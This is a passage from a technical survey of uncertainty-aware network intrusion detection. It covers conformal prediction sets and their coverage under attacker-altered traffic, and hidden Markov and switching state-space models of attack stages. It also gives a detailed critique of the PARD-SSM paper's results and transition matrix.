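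An analyst may care more about the share of alerts that are false than about the share of benign events that trigger an alert. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected value of that first share, called the false discovery rate, at or below a target *q*, such as 10%. It sorts the p-values of *m* events, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and raises alerts for the events with the *k* smallest p-values. The p-values are dependent because they share one calibration sample. If that sample happens to contain low scores, every new event looks more unusual, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average.

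This control requires a lot of benign data when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million events are attacks, all of them score higher than the benign events, and *q* is 10%. With 9,999 calibration scores, about 200 events will have the smallest possible p-value of 0.0001. The procedure raises no alerts because it would need 1,000 events with that p-value. It needs roughly 90,000 calibration scores to detect these attacks. A "true discovery" is any event from outside the benign distribution, even if the event is harmless.

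### From one score to a set of labels

For a classifier, conformal prediction can output a prediction set, a set of labels built to contain the true one with a stated probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. The operator takes *n* labelled events that the classifier did not train on and gives each the score

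*s*ᵢ = 1 − (the probability the classifier gave to the true label)

A high score means the classifier gave the true label a low probability. For coverage of 1 − α, the threshold *q̂* is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 300 events and 95% coverage, 301 × 0.95 = 285.95, so the threshold is the 286th smallest score. The prediction set for a new event contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − *q̂*.

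Suppose *q̂* is 0.8, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. A flow with probabilities of 0.55 for denial of service, 0.30 for a scan, 0.10 for benign and 0.05 for password guessing gets the set {denial of service, scan}. A flow that is benign with probability 0.97 gets {benign}. If no label reaches 0.2, the set is empty.

The guarantee again follows from ranks. The score of the new event's true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 301, so it is among the lowest 286 with probability 286/301, or just over 95%. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong.

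However, the 95% is an average over all flows, so a particular set may not have a 95% chance of being right. Sets with one label might be right 99% of the time and sets with two labels only 80%. On a network where one flow in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that always outputs {benign} misses every attack but still has 99.99% coverage.

### Traffic that attackers can change

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested how coverage holds up when attackers alter their traffic. Li fine-tuned language models on labelled flows to serve as detectors. Each model received a flow's features as text and computed how likely each of five labels was to follow. Li rescaled these likelihoods to add up to 1, then applied split conformal prediction with a 95% coverage target.

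An attacker has some control over features such as the number of packets sent, their total size and the duration of a flow. Li changed such features at random within a set range, then recalculated the features that depend on them, such as packet rates. The main experiments used LLaMA3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on three datasets: CIC-IDS-2018, a successor to CICIDS2017; RT-IoT2022, which has traffic from connected devices; and HIKARI-2021, which includes encrypted attack traffic. The table gives results for the smaller of two ranges:

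| Dataset | Coverage, calibrated on unchanged traffic | Coverage, calibrated on changed traffic | True label ranked first | True label in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.849 | 0.946 | 92% | 100% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.390 | 0.950 | 32% | 59% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.090 | 0.967 | 15% | 52% |

A threshold calibrated on unchanged traffic gives too little coverage on all three datasets. Coverage is lowest on RT-IoT2022, where only 9% of the label sets contain the true label. Applying the same kind of random change to the calibration flows as to the test flows makes the two exchangeable again and restores coverage to about 95%.

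The restored sets are much more useful on HIKARI-2021 than on CIC-IDS-2018. On HIKARI-2021 they usually contain about one label, because the changed features still let the model rank the true label near the top. On CIC-IDS-2018 they average 4.2 of the five labels. Li sends a flow to an analyst unless its set contains exactly one label, so at least 80% of the CIC-IDS-2018 flows go to an analyst.

Conformal prediction determines how far down the model's ranking each label set extends, but it cannot improve the ranking. On the changed CIC-IDS-2018 flows, the true label was among the top four only 92% of the time, so 95% coverage is impossible without sometimes including the label the model ranks last. A method that ignored the flow's features could also achieve 95% coverage by listing all five labels for a random 95% of flows and none for the rest. Its sets would average 4.75 labels, not many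 more than the model's 4.2.

Li repeated the test with two other language models and with XGBoost and found the same pattern on each dataset. The loss of information therefore seems to come from the changed features rather than from a weakness in one type of model.

Li also tried weighted conformal prediction, which keeps the unchanged calibration flows but gives more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. Coverage stayed at 0.386 on CIC-IDS-2018 and rose to 0.506 on RT-IoT2022. Under the larger changes, coverage was 0.16, 0.73 and 0.64 on the three test samples. Li's explanation is that changed and unchanged flows barely overlap, so a few calibration flows receive nearly all the weight.

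Each coverage figure in the table is an average over three samples, each with 300 calibration flows and 300 test flows. Chance alone would move a single sample's coverage by one or two percentage points in either direction. That can't explain a fall from 95% to 39%, but it may explain the difference between 95.0% and 96.7%. The CIC-IDS-2018 test flows included no probes, so one of the five candidate labels was never correct.

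Calibrating on changed traffic works only if the operator can reproduce the attacker's changes. When Li simulated an attacker who adapted to the detector, coverage fell below 95% again. One defence is to train the detector only on features that an attacker cannot alter, directly or indirectly, so that the attacker's changes do not affect the prediction set. Li tested this only on the RT-IoT2022 dataset, where it reduced accuracy on unchanged traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points, from more than 99%.

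### Rare classes and per-class thresholds

Overall coverage can be high even when coverage of rare attacks is low. After Li restored overall coverage to about 95%, the sets still contained the right label as little as 48% of the time for "exploitation" attacks on HIKARI-2021 and 60% of the time for "credential access" attacks on CIC-IDS-2018. More calibration data did not help, because the common classes still largely determined the threshold.

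A separate threshold for each class can fix this. To decide whether "exploitation" belongs in a set, the software compares its score only with those of calibration flows that were exploitation attacks. This guarantees 95% coverage for each class, provided new flows of that class are exchangeable with its calibration flows. The lowest coverage of any class rose from 0.48 to 0.98 on HIKARI-2021 and from 0.60 to 0.94 on CIC-IDS-2018. The sets grew noticeably on HIKARI-2021 but barely changed on CIC-IDS-2018, where they already contained most of the labels. A rare class may have only a few dozen flows in samples this small, so the per-class figures are less precise than the overall ones.

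For 95% coverage, a class needs at least 19 calibration examples. With 18, the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the label has to go into every set. Collecting 19 confirmed examples of a rare attack may take a long time.

Per-class thresholds can also give valid sets when attacks are far more common in the calibration sample than on the live network. Coverage within a class does not depend on how common the class is, as long as the flows in each class look the same in the sample as they do on the network. Per-class thresholds therefore don't need the base-rate correction that Platt scaling does, although the operator still can't tell from a set how likely an attack is.

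The error rate α can also be set separately for each class. At 95% coverage for benign traffic, up to 5% of benign flows get label sets without "benign". Alerting on all of these would produce up to 50,000 false alarms per million benign flows. To get the earlier rate of 100 per million, an operator would have to set α to 0.0001 for benign traffic, which requires at least 9,999 benign calibration flows, but could keep 0.05 for the attack classes. Alerting whenever "benign" is missing is the same as applying a conformal p-value to a single score, one minus the probability of "benign".

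None of this can correctly label a new type of attack. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) points out that existing conformal methods assume a complete list of labels. A set of known labels can't contain an unknown one, so coverage for a new attack type is zero. The set might be empty, which would at least alert an analyst, but if the classifier confidently mistakes the attack for benign traffic, the set will be {benign}.

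### Deciding when a detector is out of date

Traffic also changes without any attacker's help. The operator can respond by giving recent calibration events more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates give a lower bound on coverage in this case:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σᵢ *w*ᵢεᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the normalized weight of calibration event *i*, and εᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution has changed since that event. εᵢ is unknown in practice, so a common choice is to keep only the latest events. A short window adapts quickly, but a window of 1,000 benign events can't produce a p-value below about 0.001. The window must also be free of attacks, like Kitsune's training traffic.

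Other researchers use p-values to decide when to distrust or retrain a classifier. Conformal evaluation computes a p-value by comparing an event's score with the calibration scores of the predicted class. If the p-value is too low, the system rejects the prediction. Many rejections suggest that the traffic has changed.

Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FIRCE*, applied this to a small neural network that labels flows as benign or malicious. They recorded traffic from ten household devices, launched several kinds of flooding attack, and then tested the system on new recordings that added another kind of flood. When rejections indicated a change, the system retrained and recalibrated itself on recent traffic. Three versions that retrained had F1 scores of at least 0.9998, and a fourth that never retrained scored 0.9999. When Barrett and colleagues trained the system on UNSW-NB15 instead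 and tested it on the household traffic, the version that never retrained scored 0.993, higher than two of the three that did. These tests were therefore too easy to show whether retraining helps. Nearly all the attacks were floods, and Barrett and colleagues leave scans, data theft and movement between machines for later work.

Their own version of conformal evaluation also lacks the usual guarantee. To save time, it trains one network and computes the calibration scores on the flows used for training. Networks usually fit their training flows better than new ones, so the calibration scores will tend to be too low and the system will reject more correct predictions than the operator intended.

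The choice of score matters for malware too. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) tested conformal evaluation on Windows programs, mostly malware compressed or encrypted to hide its code. The rate of wrongly accepted predictions was 22.8% with scores based on one model's probabilities and 16% with scores based on the uncertainty of several neural networks. The most useful uncertainty measures were total entropy and its aleatoric part, rather than the disagreement between networks, which is supposed to identify unfamiliar inputs.

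A longer test on Android malware found both a benefit and a problem. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) ran classifiers on 30 months of apps, updating them with 400 new labels a month. They compared ordinary confidence with Transcendent, a conformal evaluation system, using thresholds meant to send about 400 apps a month to analysts. Because the thresholds were based on this quota instead of a target coverage, the comparison tests how well conformal scores rank errors.

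Rejecting the least confident predictions of DeepDrebin, a neural network, lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps from 0.385 to 0.311, because the rejected predictions included many correct detections of malware. With the better of two conformal versions of the same network, rejection raised the F1 score from 0.384 to 0.454. But the conformal scores became less reliable over time. The chance that a wrong prediction was scored as more uncertain than a correct one fell from 71% in the first six months to 61% in the last six, while for DeepDrebin's ordinary confidence it fell from 72% to 65%. The ordinary and conformal versions had selected different apps for labelling, so some of this difference may come from their training. With any of the 16 methods that Herzog and colleagues compared, an analyst who reviewed the 400 most uncertain predictions each month would have seen at most a third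 of that month's errors.

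## PARD-SSM: a probabilistic sequence model that names the attack stage

A conformal prediction set can narrow a flow down to a few types of attack, but the stage an attack has reached depends on what happened before that flow. Probabilistic sequence models can take the order of events into account, and researchers have applied them to attacks for more than twenty years. Hiremath and colleagues offer a recent one, PARD-SSM, as an alternative to neural detectors. They criticise neural detectors for being opaque, for not providing attack stages or calibrated uncertainty, for needing a graphics processor, and for reacting only to attacks already under way. The hardware complaint does not apply to small networks. Talpini and colleagues' plain network took about 2 microseconds per flow on an eight-core workstation, while PARD-SSM takes 1.14 milliseconds on one core.

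### Hidden Markov models of attacks

A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes a system that moves through stages nobody can observe directly. Each stage makes some observations more likely than others. In work on multi-stage attacks, the stages are usually the attacker's steps, and the observations are often alerts from an existing detector. The model has a starting probability for each stage, a probability *a*ᵢⱼ of moving from stage *i* to stage *j*, and a probability *b*ⱼ(*o*) that stage *j* produces observation *o*. The next stage depends only on the current one, not on how long the attacker has spent there.

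The forward pass works through the observations in order and computes

αₜ(*j*) = *b*ⱼ(*o*ₜ) Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(*i*)·*a*ᵢⱼ

The sum predicts the next stage from the previous one, and *b*ⱼ adjusts the prediction to the new observation. Dividing each αₜ(*j*) by their total gives the probability of each stage given everything observed so far. The backward pass starts at the end of the recording, with every β equal to 1, and computes how well each stage explains what came later:

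βₜ(*i*) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ·*b*ⱼ(*o*ₜ₊₁)·βₜ₊₁(*j*)

The product αₜ(*i*)·βₜ(*i*), again divided by its total, is the smoothed probability γₜ(*i*), which uses the whole recording.

Suppose a scan begins in any minute with probability 0.05 and continues into the next minute with probability 0.9. A certain alert is ten times as likely during a scan as in normal traffic. If the alert appears in two consecutive minutes on a previously normal network, the forward pass gives a 34% probability of a scan after the first alert and 84% after the second. The backward pass then raises the probability for the first minute from 34% to 77%, because the second alert makes it more likely that the scan had already begun. An analyst reviewing the incident later can use the 77%, but a live detector has only the 34% when the first alert arrives.

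If the training data is labelled with the stage at each time step, estimating the model's probabilities requires only counting. Otherwise, the Baum–Welch algorithm alternates between estimating the stages with the two passes and re-estimating the probabilities. It groups similar stretches of data but cannot name the groups. Wang and Stadler (2024), in *IT Intrusion Detection Using Statistical Learning and Testbed Measurements*, ran 2,000 scripted attacks on an emulated network. An HMM trained on labelled sequences named 92% of the attacker's actions correctly. Without labels the figure was 69%, and the researchers still needed 100 labelled sequences to match the groups to actions. Neural networks can also name attack steps, and a recurrent one trained on labels reached 99%.

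Recordings of complete multi-stage attacks are scarce. To work around this, Shawly, Elghariani and colleagues (2018), in *Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models*, took a public dataset from 2000 that contains two such attacks and altered its timestamps and addresses to make attacks overlap. When attacks overlap, a ping from a second attacker can make it look as if the first has gone back to scanning. They addressed this by either treating unrelated alerts as a special observation or separating the attacks before applying a hidden Markov model to each.

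In *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction*, Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues (2026) instead generated 126,948 synthetic alerts. Their combination of a neural network and an HMM named up to 100% of stages correctly, but the alerts followed the same attack life cycle that is built into the model. *ChainWatch* (2026), which tracks attacks on AI agents that use outside tools, sets its transition probabilities by hand until labelled data become available. In *Analysis of hidden Markov model learning algorithms for the detection and prediction*, Chadza, Kyriakopoulos and Lambotharan (2020) found that good parameters are hard to obtain even with data.

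### A dynamical model for each stage

An HMM treats observations as independent once the stage is known, but traffic in one second usually resembles traffic in the second before. PARD-SSM therefore adds a second hidden layer that changes gradually. Every second, the model computes 17 measurements *y* of the traffic, covering timing, ports and protocols, packet contents, and behaviour such as failed connections. One is the entropy of the destination ports, which is 0 bits if every packet goes to the same port and 10 bits if packets are spread evenly over 1,024 ports, as they might be in a scan.

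PARD-SSM has four stages: normal, reconnaissance, intrusion and exfiltration. (Hiremath and colleagues call the third one "lateral movement" when they define the model and "intrusion" in the results, although breaking in and moving between machines call for different responses.) In stage *s*, eight hidden numbers *x* evolve and produce the measurements as follows:

*x*ₜ = *A*ₛ*x*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ + noise

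*y*ₜ = *C*ₛ*x*ₜ + noise

The matrix *A*ₛ determines how the hidden numbers change from one second to the next, and *C*ₛ determines how they appear in the measurements. The term *u*ₜ accounts for known events such as scheduled backups. Each stage also has its own noise levels. In normal traffic, disturbances should die away, while during exfiltration outbound data should keep growing. In an invented example with one hidden number, *A* = 0.8 would shrink a burst of 100 units to 11 within ten seconds, and *A* = 1.02 would let it grow to 122.

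A Kalman filter predicts the next measurements from such equations, compares them with the actual ones and corrects its estimate of *x*. PARD-SSM runs one filter for each stage. If *e* is a filter's prediction error and *S* is the covariance it expected the error to have, the support for that stage is

log Λₜ(*s*) = −½[17 log 2π + log|*S*| + *e*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*e*]

This replaces *b*ⱼ in the forward and backward passes, so a stage becomes more probable when its filter predicts the traffic better than the others do.

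The combination is called a switching state-space model. In *Variational Learning for Switching State-Space Models* (1998), Ghahramani and Hinton developed the approximation that PARD-SSM builds on and tested it on artificial data and on the breathing of a patient with sleep apnea.

### Too many possible histories

Each window could be in any of the four stages, so 100 windows have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible histories. An HMM has just as many, but its forward pass can merge all histories that end in the same stage, because only the current stage affects the future. In a switching model, two histories that both end in exfiltration give different estimates of *x*, which also affect the future. An exact calculation therefore needs a separate bell curve for every history, or *K*ᵀ curves for *K* stages and *T* windows.

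PARD-SSM replaces the exact posterior with a product of two simpler distributions, *q*(*x*)·*q*(*s*), one for the hidden numbers over time and one for the stages over time. Each keeps the links between successive windows, but the product leaves out the connection between the stage and the hidden numbers. The algorithm should then improve the two distributions in turn, first holding the stage probabilities fixed and estimating *x* with a smoother that uses a weighted average of the four *A* matrices, then holding *x* fixed and updating the stages with the forward and backward passes. Computation grows in proportion to *T*(*K*² + *n*³), where *n* is the number of hidden numbers. Hiremath and colleagues usually quote *TK*², which omits the larger term, since *K*² is 16 and *n*³ is 512 with four stages and eight hidden numbers.

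The published algorithm, however, runs the four Kalman filters only once, before the loop begins. Nothing inside the loop changes the resulting values of Λ, so every repetition produces the same stage probabilities. As printed, PARD-SSM amounts to an HMM on top of four filters, each run as if its own stage had applied since the recording began.

### Online updates and the alert rule

PARD-SSM continually adjusts its noise levels and transition probabilities to the traffic. After each window, it moves every transition probability 1% of the way towards the latest estimate, so the weight of an old window halves after 69 updates, or just over a minute. For any stage that has recently had a noticeable probability, the transition probabilities mostly reflect the last few minutes. Traffic does change, but a few minutes is a short period for learning about something as rare as the steps of an attack.

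To decide whether to raise an alert, PARD-SSM first predicts the stage probabilities γ̂ₜ from those of the previous window, using the transition matrix. It then compares them with the probabilities γₜ it arrives at after taking the new traffic into account:

KLₜ = Σₛ γₜ(*s*) log[γₜ(*s*)/γ̂ₜ(*s*)]

This Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the new window changed the stage estimate. PARD-SSM raises an alert when the divergence exceeds a threshold. A traffic spike that still looks normal should leave the estimate almost unchanged and raise no alert.

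The alert record contains the time, the probability of each stage, the most probable stage, the KL score, an entropy, and a forecast for the next window. An analyst could use most of these directly, and an ordinary anomaly score provides none of them. The entropy is harder to use. It covers the stages of every window so far, so it tends to grow as the detector runs, whether or not the current stage is in doubt.

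### Reported results

Hiremath and colleagues compared PARD-SSM with four other systems on CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. Their neural baseline is a bidirectional long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network. An isolation forest is a set of random trees that separates unusual points quickly:

| System | F1, CICIDS2017 | F1, UNSW-NB15 | False-positive rate | Warning before onset |
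|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snort (signatures) | 0.613 | 0.591 | High | None |
| LSTM | 0.744 | 0.761 | Moderate | None |
| Isolation forest | 0.701 | 0.689 | Moderate | None |
| One Kalman filter | 0.680 | 0.655 | Moderate | None |
| PARD-SSM | 0.982 | 0.971 | Low | About 8 minutes |

PARD-SSM identified the correct attack stage 86.1% of the time on CICIDS2017 and 83.4% on UNSW-NB15. Removing the KL rule lowered its F1 score on CICIDS2017 to 0.941, and removing online updating lowered it to 0.961.

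The paper describes its false-positive rates only in words. If the F1 score of 0.982 counts one-second windows, false alarms and missed attacks together equal 3.7% of the correct detections. If attacks also fill a fifth of the windows, up to 0.9% of benign windows could raise an alert, or nearly 800 false alarms in a day of benign traffic. The true figure may be far lower, but an operator can't judge from "low" whether the team could handle the alerts.

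The stage accuracies have no baseline for comparison. According to the schedule in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, attacks take up about eight of the 40 recorded hours. A detector that always answered "normal" would be right about 80% of the time over the whole week, so 86.1% may be only a modest improvement. Hiremath and colleagues report no stage accuracy for the baselines because they consider them unable to name stages. But the LSTM could have been trained on stage labels, and an ordinary HMM would have been another obvious baseline.

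It is also unclear which stage counts as correct, because both datasets label types of attack and the paper does not explain how it converted these to stages. Most of Wednesday's attacks in CICIDS2017 are denial of service, which fits none of the four stages. For UNSW-NB15, Hiremath and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce 49 features to 17 components. Each component combines features, so a dynamical model designed around port diversity or outbound volume no longer receives those measurements.

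The PARD-SSM paper splits the data 60/20/20 by time. If the training set is the first 60% of the week, it ends around Wednesday and contains password guessing, denial of service and the Heartbleed exploit. The schedule lists no scans or infiltration before Thursday. The LSTM's low score is plausible in such a test, since Santillana's detectors also did much worse when they were trained on earlier days and tested on Friday's attacks. PARD-SSM's score of 0.982 is surprising, and the paper does not explain how the model recognises stages that its training data barely contain.

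One of the speed claims is wrong. Hiremath and colleagues claim more than 10 million flows a second, but at 1.14 milliseconds per flow, 16 cores can process only about 14,000.

### What the transition matrix implies

The paper includes the transition matrix that PARD-SSM learned from CICIDS2017. Each row gives the probabilities of the next stage. The average stay in a stage is 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability of remaining in it:

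| Current stage | Normal next | Reconnaissance next | Intrusion next | Exfiltration next | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 12.5 windows |
| Reconnaissance | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 4.5 windows |
| Intrusion | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 3.6 windows |
| Exfiltration | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 16.7 windows |

With one-second windows, normal traffic lasts an average of 12.5 seconds before an attack begins, and reconnaissance lasts 4.5 seconds. These durations could be even shorter, because Hiremath and colleagues report about 2.8 million observations from CICIDS2017, which covers 40 hours, or only 144,000 seconds. Either the windows overlap heavily or the observations are individual flows, and in both cases there are about 19 steps per second.

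In the long run, the shares of time the network would spend in each stage are the solution of π*A* = π, where *A* here is the transition matrix and the four values of π add up to 1. These shares are about 20% normal, 8% reconnaissance, 13% intrusion and 59% exfiltration. The network would be under attack about 80% of the time, nearly the reverse of the actual schedule, and would leave the normal stage about 1,400 times a day.

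The forward steps are the most common moves between stages in the matrix, but it also contains a 5% chance of returning from reconnaissance to normal and a 2% chance of returning from exfiltration. These returns conflict with Hiremath and colleagues' view that the matrix is evidence PARD-SSM learned an orderly and irreversible kill chain. If the chain were irreversible, the network would end up in exfiltration permanently.

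The short stays suggest that the four groups may not be attack stages. PARD-SSM learns the groups from unlabeled traffic, so the fourth group, which is interpreted as data theft, could consist of ordinary large downloads. The very short memory of the online updates may also partly explain the short stays, because the final matrix could describe a few unusual minutes instead of the whole training period.

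To forecast several windows ahead, PARD-SSM multiplies the matrix by itself. (Tijjani and colleagues use the same calculation to fill in steps that a detector missed.) Starting from normal traffic, the published matrix gives:

| Seconds ahead | Normal | Reconnaissance | Intrusion | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 56% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 16 | 37% | 16% | 15% | 32% |
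| 32 | 24% | 10% | 14% | 52% |
| 480 | 20% | 8% | 13% | 59% |

PARD-SSM's forecasts for more than about a minute ahead are within one percentage point of each stage's long-run share, whichever stage they start from. It therefore predicts "exfiltration" as the most likely stage eight minutes ahead whether the network is quiet or under attack.

Whenever PARD-SSM is confident of the current stage, its one-step forecast repeats that stage as the "predicted stage" in the alert record, because the largest probability in every row of the transition matrix is for staying in the same stage. Forecasting the next stage is hard for HMMs in general. *Learning to Learn Sequential Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models* reports a best accuracy of 78.9% for predicting the three most probable next stages.

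### The eight-minute warning

Hiremath and colleagues attribute the early warning to the transition matrix's probabilities of moving to a later attack stage. These probabilities do not change as an attack approaches. During normal traffic, the model always forecasts a 7% chance of reconnaissance one second later and a 59% chance of exfiltration eight minutes later. An early alert is therefore justified only if it responds to something in the traffic.

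The paper illustrates one case, an hour of CICIDS2017 that it describes as a port scan followed by infiltration. The probability of reconnaissance starts rising at minute 10, PARD-SSM raises an alert at minute 12, and the labelled attack begins at minute 20. Under the published matrix, 12 straight minutes of normal traffic have a probability of about 1 in 10²⁶, so the example fits the model badly.

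The example doesn't match the dataset's schedule either. On Thursday, the infiltration attacks ran from 14:19 to 15:45, and the attacker launched the port scan from a computer they had already entered. A separate port scan ran on Friday from 13:55 to 15:29, but a flood of requests, not infiltration, followed it. The paper gives no date or time for the example.

An attack that was already running could explain an early alert. Thursday's last infiltration started at 15:04, but at 14:56, eight minutes earlier, the attacker was targeting a Mac on the same network. If 15:04 is the labelled onset in the example, PARD-SSM detected the earlier attack, and its alert was counted as a forecast of the later one.

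The illustrated probabilities are also smoothed, so they use traffic from after the alert. Later traffic is also what raised the probability of a scan from 34% to 77% in the earlier example. Because the stays are so short, the effect of later traffic should fade within a minute or so, so smoothing probably doesn't account for the full eight minutes. A fair test would still use the forward pass alone, as a live detector must.

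Early alerts should also count as false positives, because the 480 one-second windows in the eight minutes before the labelled onset are labelled benign in the dataset. Hiremath and colleagues do not explain how they scored these windows. They gave the other four systems no warning time because, they argue, those systems can only react. But if the traffic at minute 12 was unusual enough for PARD-SSM to detect, the isolation forest's score may have risen too.

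The eight-minute warning time is supposed to be an average, but the paper doesn't report the number of attacks or how much the warning time varied. The version without online updating and the version without the KL rule also gave about eight minutes of warning, so neither part can be responsible for it.

### Which changes raise an alert

The published matrix makes it possible to calculate the alert signal. If PARD-SSM is certain of one stage in one window and certain of another in the next, the KL score reduces to −log *a*, where *a* is the transition probability between them:

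| Change | Transition probability | KL score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to reconnaissance | 0.07 | 2.66 |
| Reconnaissance to intrusion | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Intrusion to exfiltration | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Reconnaissance to normal | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Exfiltration to normal | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Exfiltration continues | 0.94 | 0.06 |

More expected steps produce weaker signals. Exfiltration usually matters most to the defender, but it produces the weakest signal of the three forward steps because it often follows intrusion. A threshold of 2 would detect the start of reconnaissance but miss both later steps. It would also trigger an alert when the attacker stops, because the return to normal is rarer than any forward step in the usual order.

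Gradual changes produce even weaker signals. Suppose normal traffic turns into reconnaissance over two windows, with the probability of reconnaissance at 50% in the first and 100% in the second. The KL scores are 0.68 and 0.86, compared with 2.66 for a sudden change. A threshold low enough to catch a sudden start of exfiltration would miss this gradual reconnaissance. An attacker could exploit this by increasing activity slowly.

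Hiremath and colleagues argue that the threshold can make false positives as rare as desired, but any detector can achieve this by raising fewer alerts. They also argue that harmless anomalies produce scores near zero, which is true only if the model still classifies the anomaly as normal. The model could mistake an unscheduled backup for exfiltration, and the matrix gives a direct move from normal to exfiltration a probability of 0.00, which means less than 0.005 before rounding. The backup's KL score would then be above 5.3, higher than that of any genuine step in the kill chain.

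The rule could work better if the system also raised an alert whenever the probability of exfiltration was high, regardless of how it reached that level. The alert record already includes that probability, but the published rule produces a record only after a sufficiently surprising change.

PARD-SSM also has difficulty with several attackers at once, because it assigns one stage to all the traffic in a window. If one attacker scans while another copies files, no single stage is correct. For this reason, Shawly and colleagues kept a separate HMM for each type of attack.

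### When a stage probability can be trusted

A calibrated stage probability is more useful than an anomaly score, but Bayes' theorem guarantees calibration only if the model fits the traffic. The transition matrix acts as a base rate. If a window looks equally typical of normal traffic and exfiltration, and the model has no other evidence, the published long-run shares give exfiltration a probability of 75% and normal traffic 25%. On a network where exfiltration occupies one second in 10,000, the correct probability of exfiltration would be about 0.01%.

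The description of each stage also has to be right. Suppose the traffic in each of ten windows is twice as likely under exfiltration as under normal conditions. If the windows are independent, the combined evidence favors exfiltration by 1,024 to 1, and equal starting odds become a probability of 99.9%. If all ten windows show the same large backup, the combined evidence may be little more than 2 to 1, which gives a probability of about 67%. PARD-SSM's hidden numbers are meant to account for this repetition, but they can only do so if real traffic follows the model's linear equations. Hiremath and colleagues acknowledge that linearity is a limitation.

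Approximate inference introduces its own error. If two hidden quantities each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best factorised Gaussian approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. This is the variance of one quantity when the other is held fixed, so the approximation ignores the possibility that both move together. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian, 2023) proves that such approximations always underestimate the variance of each quantity and the overall entropy.

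*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not make every prediction overconfident. In the example, the variance of the sum of the two quantities falls from 3.8 to 0.38, but the variance of their difference rises from 0.2 to 0.38. For linear regression, the paper proves that predictions are on average too uncertain for data like the training data and too certain for inputs drawn equally from all directions. That would be a problem in an intrusion detector, where uncertainty estimates matter most for traffic unlike anything in the training data.

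PARD-SSM's approximation is less drastic because it separates only the stage from the hidden numbers. Even so, a large upload may be explained well by either exfiltration with a growing volume or normal traffic with a burst that will soon fade. The exact posterior can keep both explanations, each with its own estimate of the volume. The approximation has to use one estimate for both, and an algorithm that updates the stage and the volume in turn can reinforce whichever explanation has the higher probability at first, pushing the stage probabilities towards 0 or 1. The entropy in the alert record would then be too low, although Hiremath and colleagues describe it as calibrated.

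Hiremath and colleagues report no expected calibration error, Brier score or other measure of calibration, so their criticism of neural detectors on this point applies equally to PARD-SSM. Checking its calibration would require reliable stage labels, and an independent researcher would also need the matrices and noise levels for each stage. The team says its code is public but withholds the parameter values because of a pending patent.

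## Neural networks trained to output attack stages

A neural network can learn to identify attack steps from labelled examples, as Wang and Stadler's did, and with one softmax output per stage it gives a probability for each. Hiremath and colleagues present stage probabilities as something neural detectors lack, but this limitation comes from the training labels rather than the network.

*Learning the APT Kill Chain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) presents a larger example, StageFinder, which tracks advanced persistent threats (APTs), long, stealthy attacks by skilled groups. Every five minutes, StageFinder builds a graph of the processes, files and network connections on the monitored machines, with links such as "this program wrote that file". Alerts from existing detectors become extra points in the graph. A graph neural network compresses each graph into a list of numbers, and an LSTM turns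 the sequence of lists into probabilities for normal activity and six attack stages. The labels come from records of what the attackers did in exercises run by DARPA, the US military research agency. StageFinder's F1 score, averaged over the seven classes, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 for two earlier methods that Phan and Bauschert rebuilt.

Phan and Bauschert do not check whether the probabilities are calibrated, and there is reason to doubt that they are. The training loss gives extra weight to rare stages, which inflates the probabilities of those stages, as training on artificially balanced classes does. It is also unclear how different the test data were from the training data, because the text describes a test on other exercises but the results tables name the exercise used for training.

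### From outputs to evidence

Softmax outputs add up to 1 even for an unfamiliar input. Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification*, used evidential deep learning to avoid this. Their network outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ for each of *K* stages, which can be zero for all of them. The evidence sets the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of stage probabilities:

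αₖ = *e*ₖ + 1  *S* = Σₖ αₖ  *p̂*ₖ = αₖ/*S*  *u* = *K*/*S*

Here *p̂*ₖ is the average probability of stage *k*, and *u* is the uncertainty, which runs from near 0 to 1. With four stages:

| Evidence | α | *S* | Highest *p̂* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0, 1) | (7, 2, 1, 2) | 12 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
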